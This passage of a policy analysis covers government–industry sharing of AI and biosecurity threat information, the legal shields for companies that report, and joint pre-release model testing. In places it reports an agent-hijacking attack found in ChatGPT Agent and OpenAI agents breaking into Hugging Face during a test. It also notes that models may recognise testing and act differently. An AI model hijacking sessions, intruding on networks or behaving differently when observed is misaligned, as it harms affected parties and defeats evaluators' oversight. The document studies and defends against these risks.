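Agencies can also divide a report with a "tear line". The text above the line is secret, and the text below it is a version for people with lower clearances or none. In a hypothetical report, the upper part might describe an intercepted conversation in which a named group discusses a toxin, while the lower part warns developers that people posing as veterinary researchers are asking about that toxin. Developers could then adjust their filters without learning who was speaking or how the agency overheard them.

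An official who worries about exposing a source can cut so much from the text below a tear line that nothing useful remains. "Hostile groups may be interested in biology" is safe to publish but useless to a developer. Hersman therefore also wants classification levels to drop automatically after a set time. An agency could go further and, before releasing the text, ask a few cleared people from industry whether they could act on it.

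Some intelligence will stay too sensitive to share in any form. CSET observes that agencies can still pass on their long experience of running secure facilities, which would help developers protect model weights from theft. The government can also run classified tests on a model and tell the developer the result without revealing the underlying intelligence. The Department of Energy already evaluates Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in this way.

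Warnings about a particular person raise a further problem. If officials tell a DNA supplier that a buyer is under investigation and the supplier refuses the order, doing so may alert the buyer. But without a warning, the supplier may ship the order. The warning therefore has to include an instruction, such as to delay the order and call a named officer, and somebody at the company must be reachable and authorised to act on it.

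### Between firms

Competing AI developers often face the same attackers. A user banned by one company can open an account with another the same day. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that all its member firms had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. The agreement lets them share this information privately and faster than by publishing it, but it binds only members, and signing it doesn't prove that they share much. Microsoft and OpenAI also work together directly to monitor attacks.

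A company is most likely to share a method that bad actors use, such as a new way of disguising a request, because this is useful to every recipient and reveals little about the company's customers. Sharing the names of suspects is more sensitive. A wrong accusation could cut a legitimate researcher off from every supplier at once, and competitors who jointly refuse to serve someone may violate antitrust law.

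DNA synthesis companies need the names of suspicious buyers more than AI developers do. If company A refuses a buyer and he goes to company B with a better story, B has no reason to suspect him because it doesn't know about the refusal. A buyer who splits an order among several companies, as Kevin Esvelt warned, exploits the same lack of shared information.

A neutral body could compare the companies' records without giving any of them the others' customer lists. Each company would use the same secret method to convert customer details, such as names, delivery addresses and payment accounts, into codes, and would send only the codes. If a company submitted a code that another had already flagged, the body would tell it that another company had raised a concern. It would then ask the customer more questions rather than refuse the order automatically. The body would need to let people correct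 mistakes and should delete flags after a fixed time.

This would catch careless buyers more reliably than careful ones, who could use a different name and address for each order. Detecting a split sequence is harder still because the body would have to compare the DNA sequences themselves, which customers regard as trade secrets. SecureDNA, a free screening system that Esvelt helped to create, already checks orders in encrypted form. A related method might let suppliers find matching fragments, but all the main suppliers, including those abroad, would have to join.

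An information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) seems a natural home for this channel. Biotechnology has had one, the BIO-ISAC, since 2021. It concentrates on digital attacks against the industry, such as malware in a vaccine factory. These attacks are a real danger to its members, but spotting a customer who wants to build a pathogen is a different job, and firms may be much less willing to share information about their customers than about hackers who attack them.

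### Why biology is harder than cyber

Biological attacks are rare, so a channel for warnings about them would rarely be used. Hersman notes that government and industry have no established way to share information about biological risks. If officials set one up, staff might leave and contact lists might go out of date before the first serious case. Exercises can partly replace experience, and Hersman suggests simulated crises in which officials and AI companies practise passing information to each other.

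Biological attacks are so rare that most of what anyone knows about the attackers comes from intelligence, which is secret for good reasons. An AI developer that wants to know how a state weapons programme might use its model has nothing like the thousands of real attacks on customers that a cybersecurity company can study.

The details can also be dangerous. When researchers find a flaw in a program, its maker can usually patch it within weeks, and after that the details mostly help defenders. Nobody can patch the human immune system that way. A report that explains exactly how a model helped someone improve a virus might be the most dangerous document in the scheme, and every additional recipient increases the chance of a leak. Export control law is another reason for caution. Hersman points out that a laboratory can face civil and criminal penalties for sending controlled technical findings,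 so saying nothing is often safer.

One case shows that these problems are manageable. Researchers led by a team at Microsoft found that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that they probably still worked but their genetic sequences got past most commercial screening. The researchers privately told the makers of screening software and helped them improve it before publishing in *Science* in October 2025. IBBIS, a biosecurity organisation, now controls access to the sensitive data. This worked because the screening could be fixed, few companies needed to know, and the researchers were willing to wait. A channel for biology could likewise share fixes and warning signs widely, but share the underlying methods only with people who need them to build a defence.

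### Where to put the hub

Proposals differ on who should coordinate threat information. Rosen and Covino would make the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the US spy agencies, the federal hub for information about AI risks. It would work with CAISI, which is better placed to hear from companies and independent testers, and would send warnings to industry at suitable classification levels.

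The main advantage is speed, since both bodies exist and the intelligence office already receives secret information that companies lack. Companies could deal mainly with CAISI, a civilian technical body. But no statute establishes CAISI, and Rosen and Covino want Congress to pass one and provide at least $84 million a year. A company with customers around the world may also hesitate to send reports to the head of the spy agencies.

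This worry has grown since the memo appeared. In October 2026 President Trump chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead a new White House task force on AI called the Super Intelligence Force. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026) quotes Clayton as saying that the public wants the government to play that role. A company may be reluctant to tell the same official about its near-misses.

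Hersman proposes a new AI Threat Fusion Center where government and companies would exchange classified information, starting with biological risks. It would have its own secure computers and cleared staff, and companies would help govern it. Firewalls would stop agencies from using the information to punish firms, and the centre would not collect foreign intelligence or enforce the law. This design comes closest to what a cautious company lawyer would want. It would also suit biology, where a few very sensitive reports matter more than many routine ones.

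A new centre would take time to build, however, and might need legislation. Hersman warns that solutions requiring new authorities and large investments may arrive too late, and she leaves open which agency would house the centre. Even with her proposed firewall, the centre would have to tell the police if a report revealed that someone was planning an attack. It could promise only that the report wouldn't be used as evidence against the firm that sent it. Her plan focuses on frontier AI companies, so it would have to be extended to include DNA suppliers and contract manufacturers.

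CSET suggests two cheaper options. The Frontier Model Forum could act as a contact point between its members and the security agencies, so that each company would not have to maintain its own relationships with them. More ambitiously, the government could support an ISAC for AI, as a bipartisan Senate group suggested in 2024. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also called for one, led by the Department of Homeland Security.

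Companies would probably trust a body they run themselves, and the Forum could start at once. But it has few members, and it represents developers as well as gathering information from them, so officials might doubt that its reports were complete. An ISAC could admit smaller firms and independent testers. Neither would be a good place for highly classified intelligence. ISACs also usually deal with hacking, so an AI version might neglect biology unless its founders explicitly assigned it that task.

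Combining these options looks better than using any one alone. An ISAC could handle the many unclassified warnings, while a small classified centre handled the few cases that need intelligence. The most important choice is to keep the body that receives reports separate from the body that punishes firms, but the United States is currently moving towards combining the two roles.

### What the United States has set up

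The main channel so far concerns software flaws. Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), required the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse within 30 days. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure would take part voluntarily. The clearinghouse would find and confirm flaws, stop participants from duplicating each other's work, and decide which repairs were most urgent.

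The White House launched Gold Eagle, its AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, on 14 July. *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) quotes an official who said that government and industry engineers would sort and fix security flaws together. Companies deciding whether to contribute would want to know which agency will run Gold Eagle from day to day and how it will protect sensitive data, but the White House had not said either, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026).

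In August CISA and the Treasury added software that checks incoming reports and removes duplicates. Valid reports then go into VINCE, the system CISA already used to coordinate the disclosure of flaws, as ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026) explains. Experts told Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, that the government had oversold the programme, though it could help organisations decide which flaws to repair first. It might well be useful, but a hospital would learn from it which program to fix and not who is trying to break in, and there is no equivalent for biology.

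The June order also sets terms for developers that let the government examine a powerful model before release. These developers can expect protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property, limits on use and disclosure, and safeguards against disloyal insiders. The terms address several of the fears that keep firms silent, but the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer couldn't rely on it to sue if an official leaked the developer's secrets.

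Three days later Trump signed *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (White House, 2026), a memorandum that gave the defence, energy and intelligence agencies 120 days to form partnerships with "willing" companies, mainly to protect advanced AI from theft. The partnerships may include threat intelligence, joint attempts to break a model's defences, and help with vetting staff. The memorandum also requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, but agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year for purposes including threat intelligence sharing. An agency can therefore keep sharing threat intelligence with a company after a contract dispute, though the company has to rely on an exception that the agency might not renew.

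Hersman thinks these partnerships are too focused on cyber and too improvised. She wrote just after the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models for more than two weeks, and she describes trust between the two sides as low.

The Super Intelligence Force has since made reporting one of its priorities. Its leaders warned companies in October that they would not tolerate delayed notification, and Clayton has said that the task force is considering mandatory reports. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* adds that its charter reportedly covers whether companies should have a legal duty to report breaches, hacks and attempts to get round safeguards. The task force's recommendations are due in February 2027. CISA has the most experience of running such channels, but it had no visible part in the task force when Trump announced it, according to Geller (2026)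 in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*. It did help to write the guidance later that month.

### How a channel decays

CISA's Automated Indicator Sharing program is a cautionary example. CISA's predecessor agency in the Department of Homeland Security launched the free service in 2016 to pass technical signs of cyber attacks from computer to computer. An indicator might be the address of a server that attackers use or the digital fingerprint of a malicious file. Congress had provided legal protection for companies that took part, and no one had to write a report by hand. Under the earlier cost-benefit rule, these features lowered both the cost of sharing and the expected loss.

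The department's inspector general reported in September 2024 that the number of indicators shared through the service had still fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022. The number of participants had dropped to its lowest level since 2017. CISA told the auditors that sharing fell mainly because one important federal agency left over security concerns about moving its information into the system. The auditors also found that CISA had not completed a strategy for recruiting and keeping participants and could not account for what the service cost.

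If many of the missing indicators were duplicates or of little use, protection fell by less than the volume did. A 2020 audit had already found that much of the information lacked the context recipients needed to act on it. A bank can't tell from an internet address alone who is using it, what they want or whether blocking it would cut off real customers.

But the two audits together suggest how such a service can lose its members. Members receive a lot of material they can't use, so they stop paying attention and have little reason to contribute. The service then depends on a few large suppliers, and when one leaves, the remaining members have even less reason to stay.

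Officials running a new channel for AI or biology could watch for this by tracking how many members have contributed in the past three months, what share comes from the largest contributor, and how often a warning led to action. In biology, the first two numbers may be tiny even when the channel works, so the third matters most. If a warning leads a DNA supplier to stop one dangerous order, that justifies years of very little traffic, but the channel needs continued funding through those years.

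## Protecting firms that share

Before a company sends anything through one of these channels, its lawyers will ask who else could obtain the report and what they could do with it. The answer depends largely on whether the report counts as cybersecurity information. US law has strongly protected such information since 2015, although Congress has twice let the protection lapse. Reports about biological misuse get much less protection.

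### The legal risks one by one

Before Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity and Information Sharing* listed companies' fears about giving the government information. Someone might obtain it through a public records request, a regulator might use it against the company, or the company might lose intellectual property rights. The Act, now part of the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, addresses all of these fears, as well as the risk of lawsuits and antitrust claims.

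A company that shares a report might be sued over the sharing itself, for example by a customer whose details it passed on. Courts must promptly dismiss such a suit if the company followed the Act's rules. However, the Act gives no immunity from suits over the failure that the report describes, such as weak security that allowed a theft.

Talking to competitors can expose a firm to antitrust risk. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that the law is too unclear for a company's lawyers to let its engineers contact their counterparts at a rival. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce antitrust law, can give an opinion on a planned collaboration, but this often takes months. They also withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in late 2024. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, testified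 that antitrust concerns had kept its members from even discussing how to counter distillation (training a model on the outputs of a competitor's model). The Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have still exchanged security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks.

The 2015 Act lets competitors exchange cyber threat information and help each other prevent attacks, but it does not permit boycotts or the exchange of customer lists. Even if the Act applied to biology, it would not protect DNA suppliers that agreed among themselves to refuse a buyer.

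Anyone, including a journalist or a competitor, can request federal records under the Freedom of Information Act, but agencies must withhold information that companies have shared under the 2015 Act. That information is also exempt from disclosure under state and local records laws.

A regulator that reads a company's report might open a case against it. The Act bars federal, state and local governments from using the information to regulate a company's lawful activities, including through enforcement, though they may draw on it when writing cybersecurity rules. Federal agencies may also use it to prosecute certain crimes, such as fraud, spying and theft of trade secrets. Because the bar covers only lawful activities, it leaves a gap: an agency that wants to punish a company will usually claim that the company broke the law.

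Finally, a report may contain a trade secret, which the law protects only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Giving information to the government under the Act does not waive that protection, and a company can designate what it sends as proprietary, but the information could still leak.

### What a company must do to qualify

The Act covers two kinds of information, both defined in the U.S. Code. A "cyber threat indicator" is information needed to describe or identify something such as a hacker's method, a flaw in a system or the harm from an attack. A "defensive measure" is a technique for countering a threat, such as a filter that blocks malicious traffic. A company may share this information only to protect an information system, and must guard what it sends and receives against unauthorised access. The Code also requires it to remove personal information that it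 knows is not directly related to the threat.

CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025) links a company's immunity from lawsuits to sending its report through a process that the Department of Homeland Security runs. The President can designate a second agency to receive reports on the same terms, but not the Department of Defense, including the NSA.

The October guidance on AI incidents, however, invites developers to share information with CAISI and the NSA. A developer that shares only with them may be exposed to lawsuits it could have avoided by sharing with Homeland Security. The safest course is to send the indicator through the official process first and then talk to other agencies, because the Act makes an exception for follow-up communications. An engineer is unlikely to know this during an incident, so the guidance should explain it.

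Sharing under the Act is voluntary. According to the copy of the statute on CustomsMobile, the Act gives agencies no power to demand information, to withhold indicators from companies that contribute none, or to make a contract depend on sharing. This protects companies from pressure but limits how agencies can reward contributors. An agency might still reserve detailed briefings for contributors.

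### Does the Act cover biological misuse of AI?

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 mostly does not protect AI developers that report biological misuse. It defines a "cybersecurity threat" as an action on or through an information system that could harm the security of a system or its data. Asking a chatbot how to make a virus more contagious doesn't fit that definition, because the danger is to people. The definition also excludes conduct that only violates a consumer terms-of-service agreement, which may describe much of the misuse that developers see. The Act also requires that firms share information to protect an information system, and a developer that reports a user to prevent an outbreak has a different purpose.

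The argument for covering jailbreaks is stronger, because the Act protects information about "a method of defeating a security control". Michael Daniel, who leads an organisation through which companies share cyber threat intelligence, says in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that the existing definitions could cover much of what AI requires. He still wants Congress to update them, for instance by adding distillation attacks. Just Security reads the Act more strictly and argues that it does not cover the current set of AI risks. CISA treats AI information as protected only if it meets the ordinary definitions, and its playbook leaves out risks to human life and health.

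The table applies the Act's wording to some typical reports, though a court might read it differently.

| What the company reports | Does the 2015 Act protect the report? |
|---|---|
| A hacker stole a model's weights | Yes, this is an ordinary attack on a computer system |
| An AI agent broke into another company's network | Probably, because the break-in harms that network even if no person planned it |
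| A new prompt gets a model to ignore its safeguards | Arguably, as a method of defeating a security control |
| A customer used an ordinary account to ask for help with a pathogen | Probably not, because the customer attacked no computer system |
| A buyer placed a suspicious DNA order | No, unless the buyer also hacked the supplier |

One provision helps a little by letting agencies use a qualifying report to prevent a specific threat of death, including one from a weapon of mass destruction. If someone broke into a university's account with an AI developer and used it to ask about pathogens, the developer could report the break-in with full protection, and the government could use that report to stop an attack. But if the same person had opened and paid for an account, the developer would probably have no protection for reporting the questions.

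### A shield that keeps expiring

The 2015 Act expired at the end of September 2025, as a government shutdown began. Congress briefly revived it, let it lapse again in early 2026, and then extended it to 30 September. CNAS's *America's AI Cyber Defense Gap Needs Congress to Act* (2026) said in March that these repeated lapses and stopgaps were undermining the certainty that companies need. The House later voted 370 to 48 for a short-term funding bill that included a further extension to 11 December, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes Stopgap Funding Bill With Key Tech Program Extensions*.

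In early December 2026 the Act had about a week left before it expired. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the House had already passed a defence bill that would extend the Act through 2035 and add a definition of AI. On 3 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took the first step towards a combined bill that would fund the government and might include the defence bill, according to *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* (Richman, 2026). Senators were still negotiating the text, so companies could not tell whether they would get a long extension, another short one or none.

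The delay is mainly about online speech, not cybersecurity. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, says he will support a long extension only if it includes an amendment to stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Roll Call reports that both parties otherwise support renewal.

Daniel has not seen "too much change" in how much companies share, but he thinks the uncertainty may have discouraged new organisations from starting to share. This is plausible because a newcomer would have to pay for software and legal review without knowing whether the protection will last, while companies that already share have paid for both. AI and biotechnology firms are mostly newcomers. A lapse could also damage Gold Eagle, the new clearinghouse for software flaws. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) quotes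 business groups as saying the administration considers the programme dependent on the Act's protections.

During the first lapse, Senator Gary Peters introduced a bill that would have protected companies retroactively for what they shared in the gap. But a lawyer deciding that week whether to approve a report could not have relied on Congress to pass the bill.

### Two older protections

The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 created a separate programme, which CISA now runs. A company can voluntarily send the government information about the security of critical infrastructure, with a statement asking for protection. If the information qualifies as "protected critical infrastructure information", agencies can't release it under freedom-of-information law. If the company submitted it in good faith, neither officials nor private plaintiffs can use it directly in a civil lawsuit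 without the company's consent. An official who knowingly leaks it can go to prison. But anyone who obtains the same facts independently may use them.

This programme is broader than the 2015 Act in one respect, because the U.S. Code definition of critical infrastructure information covers physical attacks as well as computer attacks. The definition also includes a company's own security tests and risk audits. A vaccine manufacturer could use the programme to report a weakness in its plant. An AI developer reporting a suspicious user would find it harder to qualify, because a plan to infect people is not obviously an attack on infrastructure.

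Section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets the President bring companies together to plan jointly for national defence, and gives them a limited defence against antitrust claims for what they do under an approved plan. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the government used it to coordinate manufacturers and distributors of medical supplies. In a future outbreak, contract manufacturers could use such a plan to decide who makes which vaccine.

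Sherwood Randall criticises these agreements as episodic and reactive, because officials set them up in response to an emergency. But officials can also set them up in advance, as the government's standing agreement with tanker owners shows. DNA suppliers might negotiate one now for a shared system that compares suspicious orders. Because the Attorney General must approve each agreement, they suit planned programmes much better than urgent warnings. They also don't stop customers from suing a supplier for disclosing their orders.

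### Making biotechnology critical infrastructure

In a report for Harvard's Belfer Center, Sherwood Randall proposes making biotechnology a critical infrastructure sector of its own, which would give it a more formal relationship with government. The United States recognises 16 such sectors, including energy, dams and financial services. Biotechnology has been a "support" subsector of healthcare since 2023. Under the proposal, the departments of Homeland Security, Defense, and Health and Human Services would be the new sector's joint lead agencies.

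Biotechnology companies could then form a council that meets regularly with a matching council of officials. They could receive threat assessments for the whole industry, take part in classified discussions and plan for emergencies. AI developers currently have no seat on the healthcare council, so officials have no standing forum for discussing biological threats with AI developers and the biotechnology industry together. A new sector could include AI developers if its founders defined it broadly enough.

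Designation alone would not give any company immunity from lawsuits or extend the 2015 Act to biological misuse. Private discussions have also become harder to arrange since March 2025, when Homeland Security dissolved the advisory council that had exempted them from federal transparency rules. Sherwood Randall notes that the legal protections of the council's planned replacement are still undecided. Companies may say little about their weaknesses if the public can attend meetings or read the minutes.

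The choice of three lead agencies is also questionable. Sherwood Randall complains that responsibility is now spread across these same departments with nobody to integrate their work. Unless one of them has the final say, that problem could continue after designation. Earlier proposals for a biotechnology sector, from Homeland Security in 2021 and a congressional commission in 2025, have not succeeded.

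### Safe harbours and carelessness

Sherwood Randall also recommends liability safe harbours, alongside binding safety rules, for companies that have independent audits, test their safeguards thoroughly and screen DNA sequences. Suppose a buyer gets a dangerous sequence past a supplier's screening and hurts people, and the victims sue. Today the supplier might have to convince a court that its precautions were reasonable. With a safe harbour, it could present a recent audit, which might end the case. This goes well beyond protecting a report, because it limits what the company owes for the harm itself.

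One objection is that companies will take less care if they don't have to pay for the harm they cause. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, instead proposes a model bill that would impose strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm even if nobody can prove the developer was careless. The institute argues that this would give developers a powerful incentive to make models safe before release.

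An example with invented figures shows when the objection applies. Suppose a new safeguard costs an AI developer $3 million and cuts the chance of a $100 million damages award from 5% to 1%. This saves $4 million in expected damages, so the developer buys it. If Congress grants the developer full immunity, the saving disappears, and a developer that cares only about money won't buy the safeguard. But if Congress protects only the developer's reports, the developer still has to pay for any harm, so the safeguard is still worth buying.

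A safe harbour based on audits falls between these two cases. The developer will buy the safeguard if the audit requires it, but has little financial reason to do more. An outdated standard could therefore do real damage in a field that changes as quickly as AI. Congress could reduce this risk by making the standard expire every year or two and denying protection to a company that ignored a danger it knew about.

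Liability has weaknesses as well. Victims have to find out what happened, and the Future of Life Institute itself points out that developers have almost exclusive access to the relevant evidence, such as test results. A company that keeps quiet may never be sued, so the threat of a lawsuit may not make it careful. A company also can't pay more than it owns, and a biological disaster could easily cost more than that. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that transparency lowers a responsible developer's exposure to liability, which would mean that careful companies need less protection. But this does little to reassure a company whose records show that it missed a warning, and a government would especially want to hear from such a company.

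For information sharing, the case for protecting a company's report is much stronger than the case for protecting the conduct it describes. Protecting only the report won't persuade every company to share, because news of a report may prompt victims to look for other evidence, but at least they couldn't use the report itself against the company.

Congress could also make protection depend on speed, for instance by shielding a report only if the company sends a short notice within 72 hours of discovering an incident. This would give the company a reason to tell the government before its lawyers finish debating. But most of the delay may come before discovery, as in the Australian Medicare case, so protection should also depend on the company monitoring or screening for incidents.

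The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, a bipartisan bill introduced on 23 July 2026, would give companies narrow antitrust protection when they work together on listed AI risks, including the use of AI to help make biological weapons. A company would have to prove that it acted in good faith and only to address those risks, and would have to restrict other uses of what it learned. Companies that wanted to delay a model together would have to notify the Justice Department first, and a court could still order them to stop. A Just Security article by people who helped shape the bill describes abuse as highly unlikely.

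The bill would reduce the antitrust risk when developers warn each other about a user who wants a pathogen. It would not stop that user from suing them over the disclosure. The bill also seems to leave out DNA suppliers that compare suspicious orders unconnected to AI, since every risk it lists involves AI.

### What regulators may do with a report

On 30 September 2026 an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. According to Axios, the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, so the disclosure did not prompt it. There is no public evidence that the FTC has used reports companies shared voluntarily, and the agency has legal powers to demand documents from them.

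Even so, a developer deciding whether to report a near-miss now has to consider how the report would look to an agency already investigating the company. The Frontier Model Forum warns that information sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear regulatory penalties. Sherwood Randall's other recommendations could increase that fear, because they would have a single federal body collect mandatory incident reports, fine companies that broke the rules and refer cases to regulators such as the FTC. Companies' lawyers would probably keep the reports as short as the law allowed.

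A good rule would let the FTC investigate a reported incident with evidence it gathered itself, but not use the report or follow leads from it. If the rule instead shielded every fact in a report from regulators, a company could protect itself from punishment by reporting its worst conduct. To make the rule enforceable, the agency that receives reports could log everyone who reads them, so that a company could check whether FTC staff had seen its report before opening a case. Congress would have to write such a rule for biology, since the 2015 Act restricts only the use of cyber threat information.

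## Testing models together before release

In a pre-deployment evaluation, government specialists test a model's dangerous capabilities or its safeguards before the public can use it. A company may find this easier to accept than reporting an accident, because nobody has been hurt and there is still time to fix what the testers find. But testing also requires more trust, since the company hands over its most valuable product, often in its most dangerous form.

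### What happens under a testing agreement

The first American agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, date from August 2024. MeriTalk reports that CAISI has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The agreements cover tests before release, assessments afterwards and joint research. The centre concentrates on risks it can demonstrate, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples.

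The company then has to decide which version of the model to provide. The public version refuses many dangerous requests, so testing it shows how well the refusals work but not what the model could do without them. Developers therefore often give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. Suppose the public version refuses 98 of 100 questions about making a toxin, while a version without safeguards answers 90 of them correctly. A casual user would get answers to at most two questions, but someone who stole the model or found a way past its safeguards could get correct answers to 90. If the version without safeguards had answered only five correctly, the two questions the public version failed to refuse would matter much less.

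CAISI's staff lead the unclassified tests. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and they give regular feedback through a task force called TRAINS. Private firms supply some of the tests. Scale AI, a company that builds data sets and tests for AI, worked with CAISI on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale tested about 30 frontier models on it. The models were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached about 67%. They usually answered even the questions they identified as ones that might have a harmful use. Scale keeps the questions private because a model that had seen them in training could score well without understanding the chemistry.

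Testing is harder when the evaluator wants to keep its questions secret and the developer wants to keep its model secret. NIST is working with OpenMined on evaluations that meet both sides' security needs. OpenMined makes software for analysing data without the owner handing them over.

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on advanced models that had not been released. The developer and the government learn the results, but the public may not. The centre has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), and Congress began asking why in August. The centre's website still lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June, so the halt is either recent or incomplete.

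A company doesn't have to act on a bad result, though it may choose to. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with a trick for hijacking the agent could have taken over the session and impersonated the user on other websites. The attack worked about 50% of the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. UK AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse and sent the company more than a dozen detailed reports, some of which also led to fixes.

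These examples show that testing can improve a product quickly when the problem is a faulty safeguard. Dealing with a model that has learned too much dangerous information is much more expensive. The developer might have to delay the release or retrain the model, and a voluntary agreement gives the testers no power to insist on either. The count of 40 evaluations also doesn't show how often an evaluation led a developer to change a model.

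### How secret knowledge gets into a safeguard

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, knows which questions would matter to someone building a bomb. It can't tell an AI company most of what it knows. Anthropic can see what people ask its model, Claude, but has to protect their privacy. Anthropic describes how the two worked around this:

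1. NNSA staff spent a year trying to get dangerous answers from Claude in a secure environment.
2. They drew up a list of signs that distinguish a worrying conversation from one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. They wrote it at a classification level that let them share it with Anthropic.
3. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a separate AI system that labels conversations much as a spam filter labels email.
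4. Anthropic generated artificial test prompts from NNSA's examples, ran the classifier on them and sent NNSA the results. NNSA checked the labels, and Anthropic refined the classifier and repeated the process.

The list works like the text below a tear line. It tells the company what to look for without revealing why.

In preliminary tests, the classifier caught 94.8% of the dangerous prompts and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones. It labeled 96.2% of all the prompts correctly. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 prompts.

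The false positive rate of zero is weak evidence because it rests on few harmless prompts. The three percentages are consistent only if about 73% of the prompts were dangerous, which would leave about 80 harmless ones in a set of 300. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations would still have about a 45% chance of flagging none of those 80. In real use, harmless conversations far outnumber dangerous ones, so a 1% false positive rate would mean that most flagged conversations were harmless.

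Anthropic found false alarms when it ran the classifier on a share of real conversations. Events in the Middle East had led people to discuss nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of those conversations. A second tool, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as discussions of the news. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running. Anthropic gives no error rate for real conversations, so outsiders can't tell how many dangerous ones the classifier misses.

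Anthropic said it would share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could copy it. The approach may be harder to copy in biology. Governments have kept much of bomb design secret, so a question that comes close to it stands out. Much of what a biological attacker would need is in published papers, and legitimate researchers ask about the same viruses every day.

### What each side gains, and what the testers lack

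Testing benefits the company directly, which incident reporting often doesn't. The company gets expertise it could not hire, and a flaw that CAISI finds before release does it far less harm than one that an attacker finds afterwards. The government gets an early look at what attackers may soon be able to do. The Associated Press reports that OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. This suggests that OpenAI values the tests, although a company might also hope that a well-funded voluntary tester will make a regulator seem unnecessary.

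The government's capacity for joint testing is currently weak. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget. Rosen and Covino proposed $84 million, which would roughly match UK AISI's budget. The work requires people who understand both AI and a field such as virology, and AI companies compete to hire them. CAISI has also lacked stable leadership. One director lost the job within days of his appointment in April 2026, his replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is filling in.

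Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a report that three senior officials would move to the White House. Some critics fear the White House will alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. A developer in a dispute with the administration might also hesitate to give it a model with the safeguards removed.

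UK AISI has more money, but it depends on companies in another country, whose models it has typically tested before release. On 22 September 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relays a *Politico* report that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share the new models with UK AISI until US authorities had tested them. A senior US official told *Politico* that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Opus 5.5 was the second model that month that Anthropic had not submitted to the institute. Neither company had confirmed the request when Kelly's article appeared.

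If the report is right, an ally can test American models only when Washington agrees. The policy may also leave American users less safe, since British testers have eight times CAISI's funding and might find flaws that CAISI misses.

### Outside evaluators inside the companies

Even a well-funded agency will miss a lot if it first sees a model just before release. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such late tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo gives three reasons why late tests fall short. A company may use a model internally long before release. Much of the danger depends on the company's own procedures, such as whether it monitors every use. And a model may recognise that it is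 being tested and behave differently. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) reports that UK AISI published guidance in October on gaps that appear while developers train and evaluate models.

OpenAI has tightened its own checks. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says a model must pass one safety review before employees use it for practical work and another before public release. OpenAI also monitors all internal uses in which a model can operate tools, and it has held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra. But the bodies that oversee these decisions belong to OpenAI or the foundation behind it.

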